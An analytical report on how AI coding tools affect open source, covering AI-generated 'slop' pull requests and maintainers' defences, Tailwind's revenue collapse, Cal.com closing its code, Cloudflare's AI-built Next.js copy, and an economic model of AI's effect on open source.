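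Maintainers merged only 0.6% of these pull requests, and half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours. The low merge rate means little, because maintainers mostly apply the label to pull requests they are rejecting. The typical flagged pull request had one commit and changed two files, the same as the typical pull request in a large study from before AI coding tools. Two-thirds of the flagged ones linked to an issue, as many projects ask contributors to do. Maintainers therefore can't identify slop by its size or by a missing issue link.

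In 13.9% of cases the contributor volunteered that they had used AI, and in another 1.6% they admitted it when asked. Raskin and colleagues also recorded why maintainers closed or flagged pull requests. They write that most got no explanation, but they counted only 439 without one, out of 1,779, or about a quarter. Maintainers closed or flagged 141 for breaking a project's AI policy and 117 simply because they looked AI-generated.

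Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged pull requests. This is a minimum, because many maintainers close slop without calling it that. For example, the search terms would not have matched DataFusion's "Prolific Author" label, and the project's surge in pull requests came after July.

Afroz and colleagues looked for the flood without relying on labels. They used the records of 294 widely used projects from 2023 and 2024 to predict what 2025 would have looked like if nothing had changed. People opened 6.8% more pull requests than predicted, or about 520 extra a week, which is fewer than two per project. The share that maintainers merged fell by only 1% overall, but by 18% for people who contributed to a project just once. The study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed in 2025. The share merged from one-time contributors may also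 have fallen because maintainers had become more suspicious of strangers, rather than because strangers' code had become worse. The study's data end in December 2025, before most of the pull requests in the slop study were opened.

Maintainers' own impressions are much gloomier. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, published in October 2026, puts the share of incoming pull requests that are slop at 25%. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, paid for the survey (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the 234 respondents were contributors and maintainers, and that those on projects with more than 50 contributors put the share at close to a third. Maintainers of these large projects now worry more about burnout than about code quality.

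The 25% is an estimate from memory, and it's unclear what respondents were counting. Zorz describes the category as "low quality or AI-generated" changes, which would include good code written with AI. The figure is better evidence of how maintainers see the pull requests they receive than of the pull requests themselves.

Reviewers reject most slop. RedMonk, a firm of software industry analysts, examined about 24,000 commits to 15 critical infrastructure projects from the first half of 2026. Less than 1% were provably machine-written. The true share is almost certainly higher, but RedMonk found no sign that slop had overrun these projects. Slop mostly takes up reviewers' time, though the faults they miss add to later maintenance work.

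### Bans, disclosure and closed doors

Yang and colleagues studied the written AI rules of 67 well-known projects as they stood in February 2026. Fourteen mainly reject AI-generated contributions, 40 accept them on conditions, and 13 apply the same quality rules to code written with or without AI. The researchers chose projects that had such rules, so the numbers don't show how common each approach is. They found such rules in only 37 of GitHub's 800 most-starred repositories. In the Linux Foundation survey, about a third of projects formally allowed AI and one in ten banned it. Among projects hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports software for running services in the cloud, fewer than 4% of survey respondents reported a ban (CNCF, 2026).

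Bans often have a legal purpose. QEMU, which lets one kind of computer imitate another, rejects AI-generated code because its copyright status is unsettled. A ban also gives maintainers a quick reason to close a pull request. But Sam Saffron, co-founder of the forum software Discourse, argues in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* that bans are unenforceable, since good code written with AI help can look exactly like code written without it. If he is right, bans mostly stop contributors who are willing to follow them.

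Saffron suggests separating prototypes, which only demonstrate an idea, from pull requests whose authors have read every line and vouch for the code. He says people should share prototypes as a video or a link, never as a pull request. His test is whether the author takes responsibility for the code, whatever tools they used. Saffron uses agents heavily and built one of his own tools mostly with them.

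Ghostty, a terminal program, allows AI-assisted contributions. Afroz and colleagues report that contributors must disclose their use of AI and understand the code they submit, and that the project penalises people who send low-effort AI work. Newcomers also need someone to vouch for them before contributing, and Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, has released a tool for this called Vouch. Agents can now fake effort, so the tool relies on a trusted person's word, which is harder to fake.

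Disclosure rules help reviewers decide how closely to read a change. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 63% said they were likely to adopt a disclosure rule, compared with 39% for verified identity or endorsement by trusted members. But the people who cause the most trouble seem the least likely to comply, since few senders of flagged pull requests volunteered that they had used AI. In the Linux Foundation survey, about one contributor in five said they never mention their AI use.

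tldraw, a library for building drawing apps, went further and began automatically closing every pull request from outsiders. It called this a temporary policy until GitHub offered better tools. Closing the door removes the cost of reviewing strangers' work, but it also rejects every useful change they would have sent. Zig, a programming language with a strict ban on AI, moved its code from GitHub to the rival site Codeberg. It expected fewer violations there because GitHub had promoted its AI features so heavily. Yang and colleagues did not test whether any of these rules work.

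### Limits on open pull requests

In June 2026 GitHub began letting projects cap how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. Drafts don't count towards the cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust (GitHub, 2026). Since August, organisations have been able to set one limit for all their projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

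Ashley Wolf explains in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that a limit makes people decide which of their pull requests matter before a maintainer sees any of them. Pull requests that a person's agent opens count towards that person's limit. A maintainer of AutoGPT, a tool for building AI agents, told GitHub that the limit had "helped us want to review pull requests again". GitHub chose which maintainers to quote, and neither it nor DataFusion has published figures on the limits' effects.

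The slop study gives some reason to expect modest results from the limit. Its 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 people, and the typical author had sent one, which a limit of three would not have stopped. The limit counts only open pull requests, so the sooner a maintainer closes a bad one, the sooner its sender can open another. It should work best against the few people who send a dozen in one evening, like the account at DataFusion, but it does nothing about someone who sends one pull request to each of 200 projects. GitHub says it is exploring controls that work across projects. It also plans to exempt some people from the limit automatically, such as those whose work the project has merged before.

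### AI reviewers

Agents might also review pull requests, as well as write them. In the Linux Foundation survey, three in four maintainers already use AI to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for logic errors. Respondents who use AI said it cuts their review time by more than 40%, but METR's first trial showed that people's estimates of their own speed can be badly wrong.

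GitHub introduced its Copilot reviewer in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compares 689 maintainers of Python projects who began receiving its reviews with 1,902 who never did, using records up to February 2026. After the reviews began, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each.

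The number of pull requests from people jumped in the first month and later fell below that of the comparison group, while the number from automated accounts kept rising. People's pull requests merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them, but this advantage shrank as changes got longer. That is bad for maintainers, because coding agents make changes much longer. Pull requests from automated accounts merged more slowly when Copilot had reviewed them.

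This last result is weak evidence about AI agents, because most of the automated accounts were simple scripts that do things like updating components. AI agents opened only 1.7% of all the pull requests. The comparison also can't fully rule out another cause for the extra workload, since maintainers are most likely to turn on an AI reviewer when their queue is already growing. Xu and colleagues do show that in its first year Copilot's reviewer came with no reduction in the number of pull requests that maintainers had to handle.

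An AI reviewer is also poorly suited to catching the faults that bother Lamb most. He often sees code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or a problem that nobody has, though he adds that people make these mistakes without AI too. To notice them, a reviewer has to know what the software's users need, and the changed lines rarely show that. Lamb also sees maintainers approving pull requests apparently just because an agent approved them, which he says has lowered the quality of the code.

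### The cost to newcomers

The main objection to these defences is that they shut out the people a project will need later. Most maintainers started as newcomers with no record. Afroz and colleagues argue that projects that shut out newcomers to survive the flood lose their future maintainers and slowly decline. A student with a three-month-old GitHub account who wants to learn how databases work comes last in every part of Lamb's order of priority. Lamb admits that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem, but he is confident that motivated people will find a way in. He also thinks open source matters less as a place to learn programming than it used to, because AI tools now teach it well and answer faster than overworked maintainers.

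AI may teach a student Rust, but it doesn't give them a record with the DataFusion team or a reason to stay. The invented example above left this out because it counted only the hours that each change saves. Suppose one of the four good newcomers would go on to do 50 hours of useful work for the project. Reviewing all 40 pull requests would then gain a net 30 hours instead of losing 20. The quick check would gain more, about 40 hours on average, even with a one-in-four chance of rejecting that person. Turning all newcomers away would still gain nothing. If the check always rejected people with new accounts, including this one, the gain would drop back to 2.7 hours.

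The kind of filter a project uses therefore matters more than how strict it is. If a project checks the work itself, such as whether it includes tests or follows the project's template, a newcomer can fix what's missing, but they can't pass a check on their history by trying harder. Wiles says Django checks the work with an automatic process that closes pull requests that don't follow the guidelines and explains what to change, and that this works surprisingly well. He recommends being extra kind in these messages. He also suggests closing contributions at weekends, because anyone who really cares about a change will come back on Monday.

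Wiles says that AI has removed most of the annoyance from his own programming, that he can now try three solutions in less time than it once took to start one, and that he produces better work for the effort he puts in. Saffron finds the tools just as useful for exploring ideas. Both know their projects well enough to judge what an agent gives them. The Linux Foundation survey suggests that newcomers gain less of this knowledge as they join. Most maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier to join a project, but more said that new contributors need extra mentoring than said they need less.

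## Tailwind CSS and Cal.com, two companies built on open code

Projects like DataFusion and Django lose time to AI-made contributions. A company that gives its code away can also lose income, because it has to sell something alongside the code. Tailwind Labs sold website templates to people who came to read its free documentation, but AI assistants gave them less reason to visit. Cal.com, which sells scheduling software, used to publish its code but stopped in April 2026, blaming AI-driven attacks. A newer danger for such companies is that agents can rebuild a product from its documentation and tests within days.

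### How free documentation sold templates

Tailwind CSS is a free toolkit for styling web pages. Developers add its short named styles, called classes, to a page instead of writing CSS, the language that controls how a page looks. In a 2025 survey cited in BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*, 51% of respondents used Tailwind, more than used any rival.

The company earned its money from a collection of ready-made page components and templates. Customers paid once, about $300 to $400, for lifetime access, an arrangement that the founder, Adam Wathan, confirmed in *Tailwind UI is now Tailwind Plus*. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* describes how a developer who had forgotten a class name would search Google, land on the documentation, notice the templates and perhaps buy them. Now a coding assistant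 supplies the class name in the editor, and the developer never visits the site.

In January 2026 Wathan wrote in a GitHub comment, quoted by Willison (2026), that documentation traffic had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although Tailwind was growing faster than ever. He had just laid off three of the company's four engineers, leaving three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee. He was replying to people who wanted the documentation in a plain-text format for language models. He had declined because this would send even fewer people to the website, the only place where customers learned about the paid products.

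Wathan gave a longer account in *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, an interview on the podcast Startups for the Rest of Us. Revenue had been falling by about $15,000 a month, slowly enough that each month looked like the low point. When he finally plotted the trend, he saw that the company would be unable to pay its staff within six or seven months. He made the cuts early so that he could still afford generous severance.

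Vercel, Gumroad, Google AI Studio, Lovable and Macroscope were quick to help, publicly promising sponsorship on 8 January, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* (2026). Tailwind had struggled to find sponsors before, but by the time of the interview sponsorship covered all its expenses. Wathan thinks some companies wanted to look good in the publicity, which a less famous project couldn't have counted on.

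On 9 September, Wathan announced in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that his team was moving to Shopify, an e-commerce company that uses Tailwind heavily. By then, Tailwind was being installed more than 110 million times a week. The code will stay free and the same people will maintain it, but the company no longer accepts new customers for the paid products that used to fund their work.

### What else could explain the fall

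Lost visits alone can't account for the lost revenue. If traffic fell by 40% and each visit earned as much as before, revenue would have fallen by 40%. If revenue fell by 80%, each remaining visit earned only a third as much as before. The podcast's host, Rob Walling, put the fall in revenue at about 70%, which would mean each visit earned half as much.

Wathan says AI was "a big part of the story", though not all of it. Sales peaked in early 2023, when many developers were still discovering Tailwind. Since then nearly all of them have heard of it, and a company that sells something once needs a steady supply of new customers. Suppose that 2% of newcomers buy a $300 product and that nobody buys it twice:

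| | Boom year | A few years later |
|---|---|---|
| Developers using the free toolkit | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Of these, new that year | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Buyers | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Revenue | $3 million | $600,000 |

In this invented example, the number of users doubles and revenue falls by 80% without AI playing any part. Tailwind's popularity therefore doesn't rule out a saturated market. Its record number of installs doesn't either, because a developer who starts ten projects with an agent installs it at least ten times.

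Free competitors had also multiplied since the peak. *Hot Take*, an opinion post on the site DEV, lists Flowbite, DaisyUI and Preline among them, and attributes the collapse to the one-off price and the competition. Walling thinks an annual subscription would have made the decline much slower. Wathan doubts it, because customers could have downloaded everything, cancelled, and resubscribed for a month whenever there was something new. He also thinks people who now generate their pages with AI would have cancelled anyway.

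AI competes with the templates themselves as well as with the documentation. Walling, who invests in small software companies, said the few that sell components to developers were also suffering badly, because people no longer look for a component when AI can write the code. This is one investor's impression of perhaps two to four companies, but it suggests that Tailwind's trouble wasn't only that it had already reached everyone.

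Data on how often first-time visitors buy would help separate the causes. If they still bought as often as in 2023, saturation would explain most of the fall in revenue per visit, but if they bought less often, AI or the free rivals would be more likely causes. AI's role in the lost traffic is clearer, because visits fell while use of the toolkit grew.

### Fewer questions and more downloads

Unlike Tailwind's figures, a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, has a comparison group. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow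 had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The true effect was probably larger, because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT too.

The study makes it more plausible that AI also drew readers away from Tailwind's documentation. It can't show how many, because posting a question takes much more effort than looking up a class name. It also measured the effect of an early chatbot that programmers had to consult in a separate window, while today's agents read the documentation themselves.

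Koren and colleagues tested the other half of the pattern, in which use grows without contact. In experiments with six coding models, they found that packages the models often recommended gained many more downloads, but not the engagement that normally supports maintainers. Popularity may explain part of the increase, because models learn from existing code and so tend to recommend packages that are already doing well. Download counts also include automatic builds, which fetch a package again each time they run. Neither problem undermines the finding that matters most for Tailwind, which is that a package can spread without bringing its authors any readers. They built their economic model of open source around this gap between use and engagement.

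A recommendation from a model is worth much more to a company that charges for use, such as Supabase, which offers an open-source database and a hosted version of it. Bleasel (2026) reports in *The value of open source* that AI tools now create over 60% of new Supabase databases. An agent that picks Supabase brings the company a potential paying customer even if nobody reads the documentation, while an agent that picks Tailwind brings only another install.

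### Why Cal.com closed its code

Cal.com makes software for booking meetings, and for five years it was a well-known open alternative to Calendly. It closed its code on 14 April 2026, and Pumfleet gave security as the only reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*. He argued that finding a flaw used to take a skilled attacker a lot of time, but AI can now search an open codebase systematically. Cal.com had also seen AI security products each report different flaws, so it couldn't tell when it had found them all. He gave no figures for attacks or flaws, and didn't mention rivals copying the product.

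The many accurate reports curl has received show that the danger is real. But Pumfleet wrote that Cal.com's public code had diverged significantly from the software its customers used, and that the company had rewritten its login and data-handling systems. It's FOSS points out that the two versions were already quite different by the time of the announcement. Attackers who studied the public code would have seen out-of-date versions of the parts they most wanted to break, so closing it probably protected customers less than the announcement implies.

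FOSS Force calls the decision "security through obscurity", protection that relies on attackers not knowing how a system works. Obscurity does help a little, because Cal.com can run AI scanners on its private code and attackers can't, but well-meaning outsiders can't either. Cal.com was also better placed than curl to stay open, because it runs the main copy of its software itself. A fix reaches its hosted customers as soon as the company installs it, while curl's fixes have to reach billions of devices. Discourse, which sells hosting for its open-source forum software, responded to Cal.com a few days later that it would stay open.

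Cal.com still publishes a version called Cal.diy under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Cal.diy leaves out features that businesses tend to pay for, such as team accounts and single sign-on (one company login for many services). Bleasel thinks AI-made copies are most dangerous to companies like Cal.com, which attract customers by being a cheaper, open version of something else, because a copy can be cheap and open too. Closing the code makes copying harder, but nothing in the announcement shows that this was a motive.

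### Next.js in a week

Two months earlier, a copy of Next.js had shown how quickly AI could rebuild a product. Next.js is a popular framework for building websites. Vercel develops it, gives it away under the MIT licence and makes its money by hosting websites. Cloudflare, which sells competing hosting, had to adapt the output of Next.js's own build tools to run on its servers, and new versions of Next.js kept breaking the adaptation.

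In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, describes how he got round this in February 2026. Cloudflare had tried to rebuild Next.js before and failed. Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the design with Anthropic's Claude. The model wrote nearly all the code and its tests, and tried again whenever a test failed. Other agents reviewed the changes. The first commit came on 13 February, and on the third day the new framework, vinext, was deploying working apps to Cloudflare's servers.

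The AI cost about $1,100 over more than 800 sessions. Faulkner's time probably cost more, since a 40-hour week at $150 an hour comes to $6,000. The total is still far less than the cost of paying a team for the months or years he estimated the job would normally take. At the same rate, four engineers working for six months would cost about $620,000.

Faulkner credits this to thorough documentation, a large set of tests, an existing build tool, Vite, to build on, and a model good enough to handle the complexity. He thinks the project would have gone much less well if any one of them had been missing. Some of vinext's tests came directly from Next.js, so the agents could use Vercel's own work to check whether they had copied a feature correctly.

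The copy had large gaps. It couldn't prepare fixed pages in advance, and Cloudflare called it experimental. Faulkner said it covered 94% of the features Next.js offers programmers, but @feedthejim, posting from the Next.js side, replied that the figure came from a 52-item checklist that gave credit for partial support. Next.js's own test suite has 13,708 cases.

Security was the most serious weakness. Vercel's chief executive, @rauchg, announced seven flaws, two of them critical. Pedhapati and Jaiswal report in *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext* that the security company Hacktron found more. Its AI tool produced 45 findings overnight, and Pedhapati confirmed 24 by hand. The worst could give one visitor another visitor's login session. Vercel competes with Cloudflare and Hacktron sells this kind of audit, but Cloudflare fixed the problems, which is good evidence that they were real.

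One of Hacktron's examples shows why good tests weren't enough. Next.js keeps logged-in users' data out of storage that all visitors share, a precaution its developers added after real incidents. They had never written it into the documentation or the tests, so the agents had no way to learn about it. A copy made from tests can miss precautions like this.

Cloudflare's vinext reached its first beta about 20 weeks after launch, but still could not prepare fixed pages in advance, according to *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1*. It has since reached version 1.0, and Cloudflare now recommends it as the default way to run Next.js on its servers. The initial week of work therefore produced a first draft, and making it good enough to recommend took months. Cloudflare's agents check Next.js for changes every day, so vinext still depends on Vercel's developers to decide what the framework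 should do next.

### Tests and licences as protection

If tests make copying easier, a company might want to hide them. In February, soon after Cloudflare's announcement, someone at tldraw, the drawing library that had already stopped accepting outside contributions, proposed moving its tests to a private repository. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, took the proposal as a sign of what open-source businesses might have to do, then added that it had been mostly a joke. Hiding the tests would have slowed tldraw's own development, and the project said its value lies in making good new product decisions, however people write the code. Copying was also less of a threat to tldraw than to an open-source company, because its licence requires people to pay to use it in finished products.

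Such licences may be a weaker defence than they look, because a licence covers the code, but an agent can write new code that does the same job. Bleasel describes the nearest thing to a test case, a Python library called chardet that detects which character set a text uses. In March its maintainer had Claude rewrite it, then replaced the old licence, which required people to share their changes to the library, with the looser MIT licence. The original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that the rewrite was not independent of his code. Two open-source lawyers, Richard Fontana and Heather Meeker, doubt that the old licence still applies, but no court has ruled on the question.

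### What customers still pay for

Bleasel replies that copying open-source code was never expensive. Cloudflare could have copied all of Next.js for free at any time, because the licence allows it. He thinks open-source projects are valuable for other reasons: people trust code that others have read, they can fix it themselves, a community forms around it, a hosted version saves them work, and the maintainers understand the problem.

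He is right about plain copies, but a plain copy of Next.js would have kept the build tools that caused the trouble. Cloudflare needed the same features on a different foundation, which used to be very expensive to build and no longer is. That expense used to protect companies like Vercel even when their licence let anyone copy the code.

Most of the advantages Bleasel lists are harder to reproduce with a cheap rewrite than the code is. The security holes in vinext support his point about trust, since the copy lacked years of scrutiny. Hosting also remains hard to replace, because somebody has to keep the service running at night and install the upgrades. Agents make it easier for people to host software themselves, though, so this advantage may shrink. Tailwind's templates were vulnerable because they needed no hosting and little upkeep, and customers who had bought them had no reason to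 pay again.

Companies do pay for maintainers. Anthropic bought Bun, a free tool with no revenue that runs JavaScript programs, and OpenAI announced a deal for Astral, which makes free tools for Python programmers. Both buyers could have copied the code, so Bleasel concludes that they paid for the people. Shopify's deal with Tailwind fits this pattern, since Shopify kept the team and dropped the products.

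Both kinds of support depend on a rich company deciding that it needs a particular project. Wathan now sees sponsorship as a fair trade because companies get faster answers to bug reports and some assurance that the software will survive. But curl offered much the same deal during its July pause, and no new company accepted.

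## An economic model in which AI coding shrinks open source

Sponsors or employers could replace the customers that Tailwind lost, but how much they would have to pay depends on how much open source relies on contact with its users. Koren and colleagues built an economic model to work this out in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, which appeared in January 2026. They reissued the paper through the Centre for Economic Policy Research and have since run the experiments with six coding models.

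In the model, "vibe coding" means any use of a package through an AI agent, whether or not someone reads the code. The main result is that if maintainers earn only from users who engage with them directly, wide use of agents leaves users worse off, even though agents make every package easier to use.

### Deciding whether to share a package

In the model, a developer pays a cost, Φ, to build a package and only then learns its quality, *q*. The minimum quality is 1, and the chance that quality exceeds some level *x* is *x*^(−γ), so most packages are mediocre and a few are excellent. With γ = 3, one package in eight has quality above 2, and one in a thousand has quality above 10.

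Each user then picks one shared package. Better packages attract more users, but the best one doesn't attract everyone because tastes differ. The number σ measures how readily users swap one package for another. Each user brings the developer a reward, π, which includes job offers, consulting work and sales. Sharing costs a fixed amount, τ, so a developer shares a package only if the rewards from its users cover that cost.

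The weakest shared package just breaks even, and from that condition the number of shared packages, *m*ₛ, follows:

*m*ₛ = π / (τ · Λ^σ), where Λ^σ = γ / (γ − σ)

With γ = 3 and σ = 1.5, Λ^σ is 2. Suppose a million users are worth $1 each to developers and sharing a package costs $10,000. Then *m*ₛ, the number of shared packages, is $1,000,000 / ($10,000 × 2), or 50. Sharing them costs $500,000, which is half of the rewards. The other half pays for development, including projects that developers don't share. If a project costs $2,000 to build, developers start 250 and share the best 50.

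The number of projects shared, *m*ₛ, depends only on the reward and the cost of sharing, not on development cost. If building gets cheaper, developers start more projects, but these compete for the same users, so a project has to be better to be worth sharing.

Users gain from having good packages, from having many to choose from, and from being able to use them easily. The model combines the three as

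*U* = average quality · *u* · *m*ₛ^(1/σ)

where *u* measures ease of use and *U* is what the paper calls welfare. Doubling the number of packages raises welfare by 59%. Developers are users too, since they build new packages out of old ones, so development cost depends on *U*:

Φ = κ^(1−β) · *U*^(−β)

Here κ is the cost of human labour, and β, which the paper sets at one third, is the weight of existing software in making new software. A poorer stock of packages therefore makes the next package more expensive to build. The paper calls this the "software-begets-software" effect, which amplifies both growth and decline.

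Even without AI, developers in the model produce too few packages because they receive only part of what users gain. Koren and colleagues put development costs at about a thousandth of the value to users.

### What happens when 70% of use goes through AI

Having chosen a package, each user can work with it directly or through an agent. If ζ is how productive an agent makes the user, compared with direct use, the share of users who choose the agent is

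*v* = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

The parameter θ measures how readily people switch between using a package directly and using it through an AI agent. With θ = 3, half of users choose the agent when it is as good as direct use, 70% when it is a third better, and 89% when it is twice as good. Having the choice makes the average package easier to use by a factor of *u* = (1 − *v*)^(−1/θ), where *v* is the share of users who choose the agent. When *v* is 70%, *u* is 1.49.

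Koren and colleagues distinguish a short run, in which only developers use AI, from a long run, in which users do too. In the short run users still read the documentation, so developers' reward stays the same and only development gets cheaper. The number of projects started rises by a factor of (1 − *v*)^(−β/(θη)), where η = 1 − β/γ, or 8/9. This factor is 0.3^(−0.125), a rise of 16%. Welfare rises by 5%, because developers have more projects to choose from when they share the best ones.

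In the long run only direct users bring any reward, so π falls in proportion to 1 − *v*. The results, relative to the start, are:

- shared packages: 1 − *v* = 0.30, a fall of 70%
- projects started: (1 − *v*)^(1 + β(1/σ − 1/θ)/η) = 0.3^1.125 = 0.26, a fall of 74%
- welfare: (1 − *v*)^((1/σ − 1/θ)(1 + β/(γη))) = 0.3^0.375 = 0.64, a fall of 36%

The table applies these formulas to the invented example.

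| | Before AI | Only developers use AI | 70% of use goes through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of building a project | $2,000 | $1,720 | $2,325 |
| Projects started | 250 | 291 | 65 |
| Packages shared | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| Average quality (index) | 100 | 105 | 95 |
| User welfare (index) | 100 | 105 | 64 |

In the last column, users find each package 49% easier to use, but they are still worse off because they have 15 packages to choose from instead of 50, and those are of slightly lower quality. AI at first cuts the cost of building a project by 12%, but the cost ends up higher than it was before AI because developers have fewer packages to build on.

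The 70% share is an illustration. Welfare would fall by 13% if 30% of use went through AI, and by 58% if 90% did.

### The 84% threshold

The long-run result assumes that someone who uses a package through an agent is worth nothing to its developer. Koren and colleagues also ask how much these users would have to bring in to keep developers starting as many projects as before. Cheaper development makes up for some lost reward, but not much. The reward per user has to stay above (1 − *v*)^ω of its old level, where

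ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

With the paper's values, ω is 0.1 and 0.3^0.1 is 0.89, so the average reward can fall by at most 11%. Since AI users make up 70% of all users, each can bring in at most 16% less than a direct user (0.11/0.7), which means at least 84% as much. If AI users bring in nothing, 84% of developers' rewards must come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants.

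Meeting this threshold keeps the number of projects that developers start from falling, but users can be better off with fewer projects. The next table applies the paper's formulas to other values, again with 70% of use going through AI.

| AI users bring in, compared with direct users | Projects started | Packages shared | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −74% | −70% | −36% |
| 35% as much | −46% | −46% | no change |
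| 50% as much | −32% | −35% | +14% |
| 84% as much | no change | −11% | +44% |
| the same | +16% | no change | +57% |

Users come out ahead once AI users bring in a little over a third of what direct users do. The paper's conclusion similarly states that quality declines only if AI users fall short by more than σ/θ, which is half. Both conditions are much easier to meet than the 84% needed to keep open source at its current scale, but the abstract's call for "major changes" in how maintainers are paid is about keeping that scale.

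### The borrowed numbers

Welfare falls in the long run only if θ is greater than σ, that is, if users switch between direct and AI-mediated use more readily than they switch between packages. Koren and colleagues find this plausible because both ways of using a package deliver the same functions. Nobody has estimated σ for open-source packages. Koren and colleagues took their value of 1.5 from a study of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles between 1994 and 2002.

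They think packages are less interchangeable than games, which would make σ lower and the loss bigger. But σ could also be higher, since an agent that needs to format a date has many suitable packages to choose from. The table shows the loss at other values of σ, with γ kept at twice σ because the paper estimates their ratio from GitHub stars.

| σ | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | −50% |
| 1.5 (the paper's value) | −36% |
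| 2 | −20% |
| 2.5 | −8% |
| 3 | none |

Koren and colleagues infer a θ of about 2.8 from experiments with autocomplete and early chat tools, including those that found a 26% gain in completed tasks and a web server written 56% faster. They use values of 3 and 4. PC Gamer's *Vibe coding kills open source claims new paper* quotes Koren stressing how fast developers took up AI coding. But he and his colleagues accept that rapid adoption alone can't settle the value of θ, because people may have switched quickly either because the two ways of working are close substitutes or because agents are far better. In the second case users gain much more from AI, and that gain offsets more of the lost variety.

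If 70% of use goes through AI, welfare falls unless AI makes the average package at least 2.2 times as useful. The paper's θ implies that AI makes it 1.5 times as useful. METR's survey respondents said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. That isn't quite the same quantity, but values in that range would reduce welfare by between 41% and 12%. The paper's finding that welfare falls holds up better under these tests than its estimate of how much.

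The other two parameters matter less. Doubling β to two thirds, which the paper treats as an upper bound, raises the welfare loss from 36% to 40% and lowers the 84% threshold to 72%. The model may also understate how much AI cuts development costs, since it assumes that AI makes packages easier to use but leaves the cost of human labour unchanged. Halving that labour cost would reduce the welfare loss to 24% but would not change the number of packages shared, which depends only on the reward and the cost of sharing.

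### If sharing gets cheaper too

Koren and colleagues also hold the cost of sharing fixed, which is harder to defend because agents can write documentation, package a release and fix small bugs. If AI cut the cost of sharing by 70%, matching the fall in rewards, the number of shared packages would not fall. In the example, $300,000 of reward and a sharing cost of $3,000 again give 50 packages. Developers would start only 75 projects and share two thirds of them, so average quality would drop by a third. The 49% gain in ease of use would offset that drop, and welfare would return to its starting level.

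The cancellation is exact because θ and γ are both 3. With θ = 4, an 11% loss would remain. The paper's formula for entry implies that cheaper sharing also leads developers to start somewhat more projects, although its text states the reverse.

A 70% cut looks far off. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind the most depended-on packages in 16 registries, the public stores from which developers install packages. Developers declared using AI in 0.48% of commits in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. These figures are minimums because they exclude undeclared use, but the declared share is still small after rising elevenfold.

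The cost of sharing could also rise, as it did for curl when security reports flooded in. In the model, if AI raised that cost by half while 70% of use went through agents, the number of shared packages would fall by 80% and welfare by 45%. AI's effect on maintenance costs therefore matters about as much to the model's outcome as the loss of engagement does, and the evidence on whether AI raises or lowers those costs is mixed.

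### What has happened since

Koren and colleagues' model predicts a long-run fall in the number of packages, but they had not measured one. Their evidence, including the figures from Tailwind and Stack Overflow, was of lost engagement. Some coverage treated the predicted fall as something they had observed. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* reported that open source was dying faster than anyone had predicted.

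Events in 2026 look more like the model's short run. People have started many more projects, and most attract no users, as the model predicts when only developers use AI. The number of packages that people use also seems to have grown. *AI has taken over open source*, by the security company Socket, counts new packages with at least 100 downloads a week on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Socket dates the change to January 2026, when it says coding tools became good enough to drive package creation.

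This is the opposite of the model's long-run prediction, but it is a weak test. Automatic builds inflate download counts, and the model does not specify how long the long run is. A maintainer may not find out that a package brings in no work until a year or two after publishing it. If the prediction is right, the first sign might be maintainers no longer updating existing packages, which would not show up in a count of new packages.

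*Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) tests a different part of the model by comparing packages published for both Python, which Copilot fully supported, and R, a statistics language Copilot did not support. In October 2021 GitHub opened its preview of Copilot to more code editors, and the number of people with access rose from under 5,000 to about 100,000. The study followed 1,351 packages for 36 months.

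Relative to the R versions, downloads of the Python packages rose by about 10%. Forks, the copies that developers make to change a project, rose by 2.6%, so engagement had not fallen. The model predicts this for the autocomplete period, when people still chose packages and read about them. But the number of projects that formally listed a package as a component grew only for the quarter of packages that other projects already built on most. This concentration was equivalent to losing about 28 of 961 packages, or 3%.

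Batikas then had models of the kind behind Copilot complete real lines of code that import a package. They suggested packages from the most popular quarter 2.33 times as often as others. The models also favoured popular packages in R, but those packages made no such gains there, which supports the view that Copilot caused the gains in Python. Batikas regards 3% as a lower bound for agents, because an agent writes the list of components itself, while a developer using autocomplete still decides what goes on it.

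In Koren and colleagues' model, AI changes how people use a package but not which one they choose. If AI also steers people towards established packages, a newcomer needs to be better than the model implies to find enough users. The total number of packages could then stay high for a while as established ones gain users, and the decline could appear mainly among new packages.

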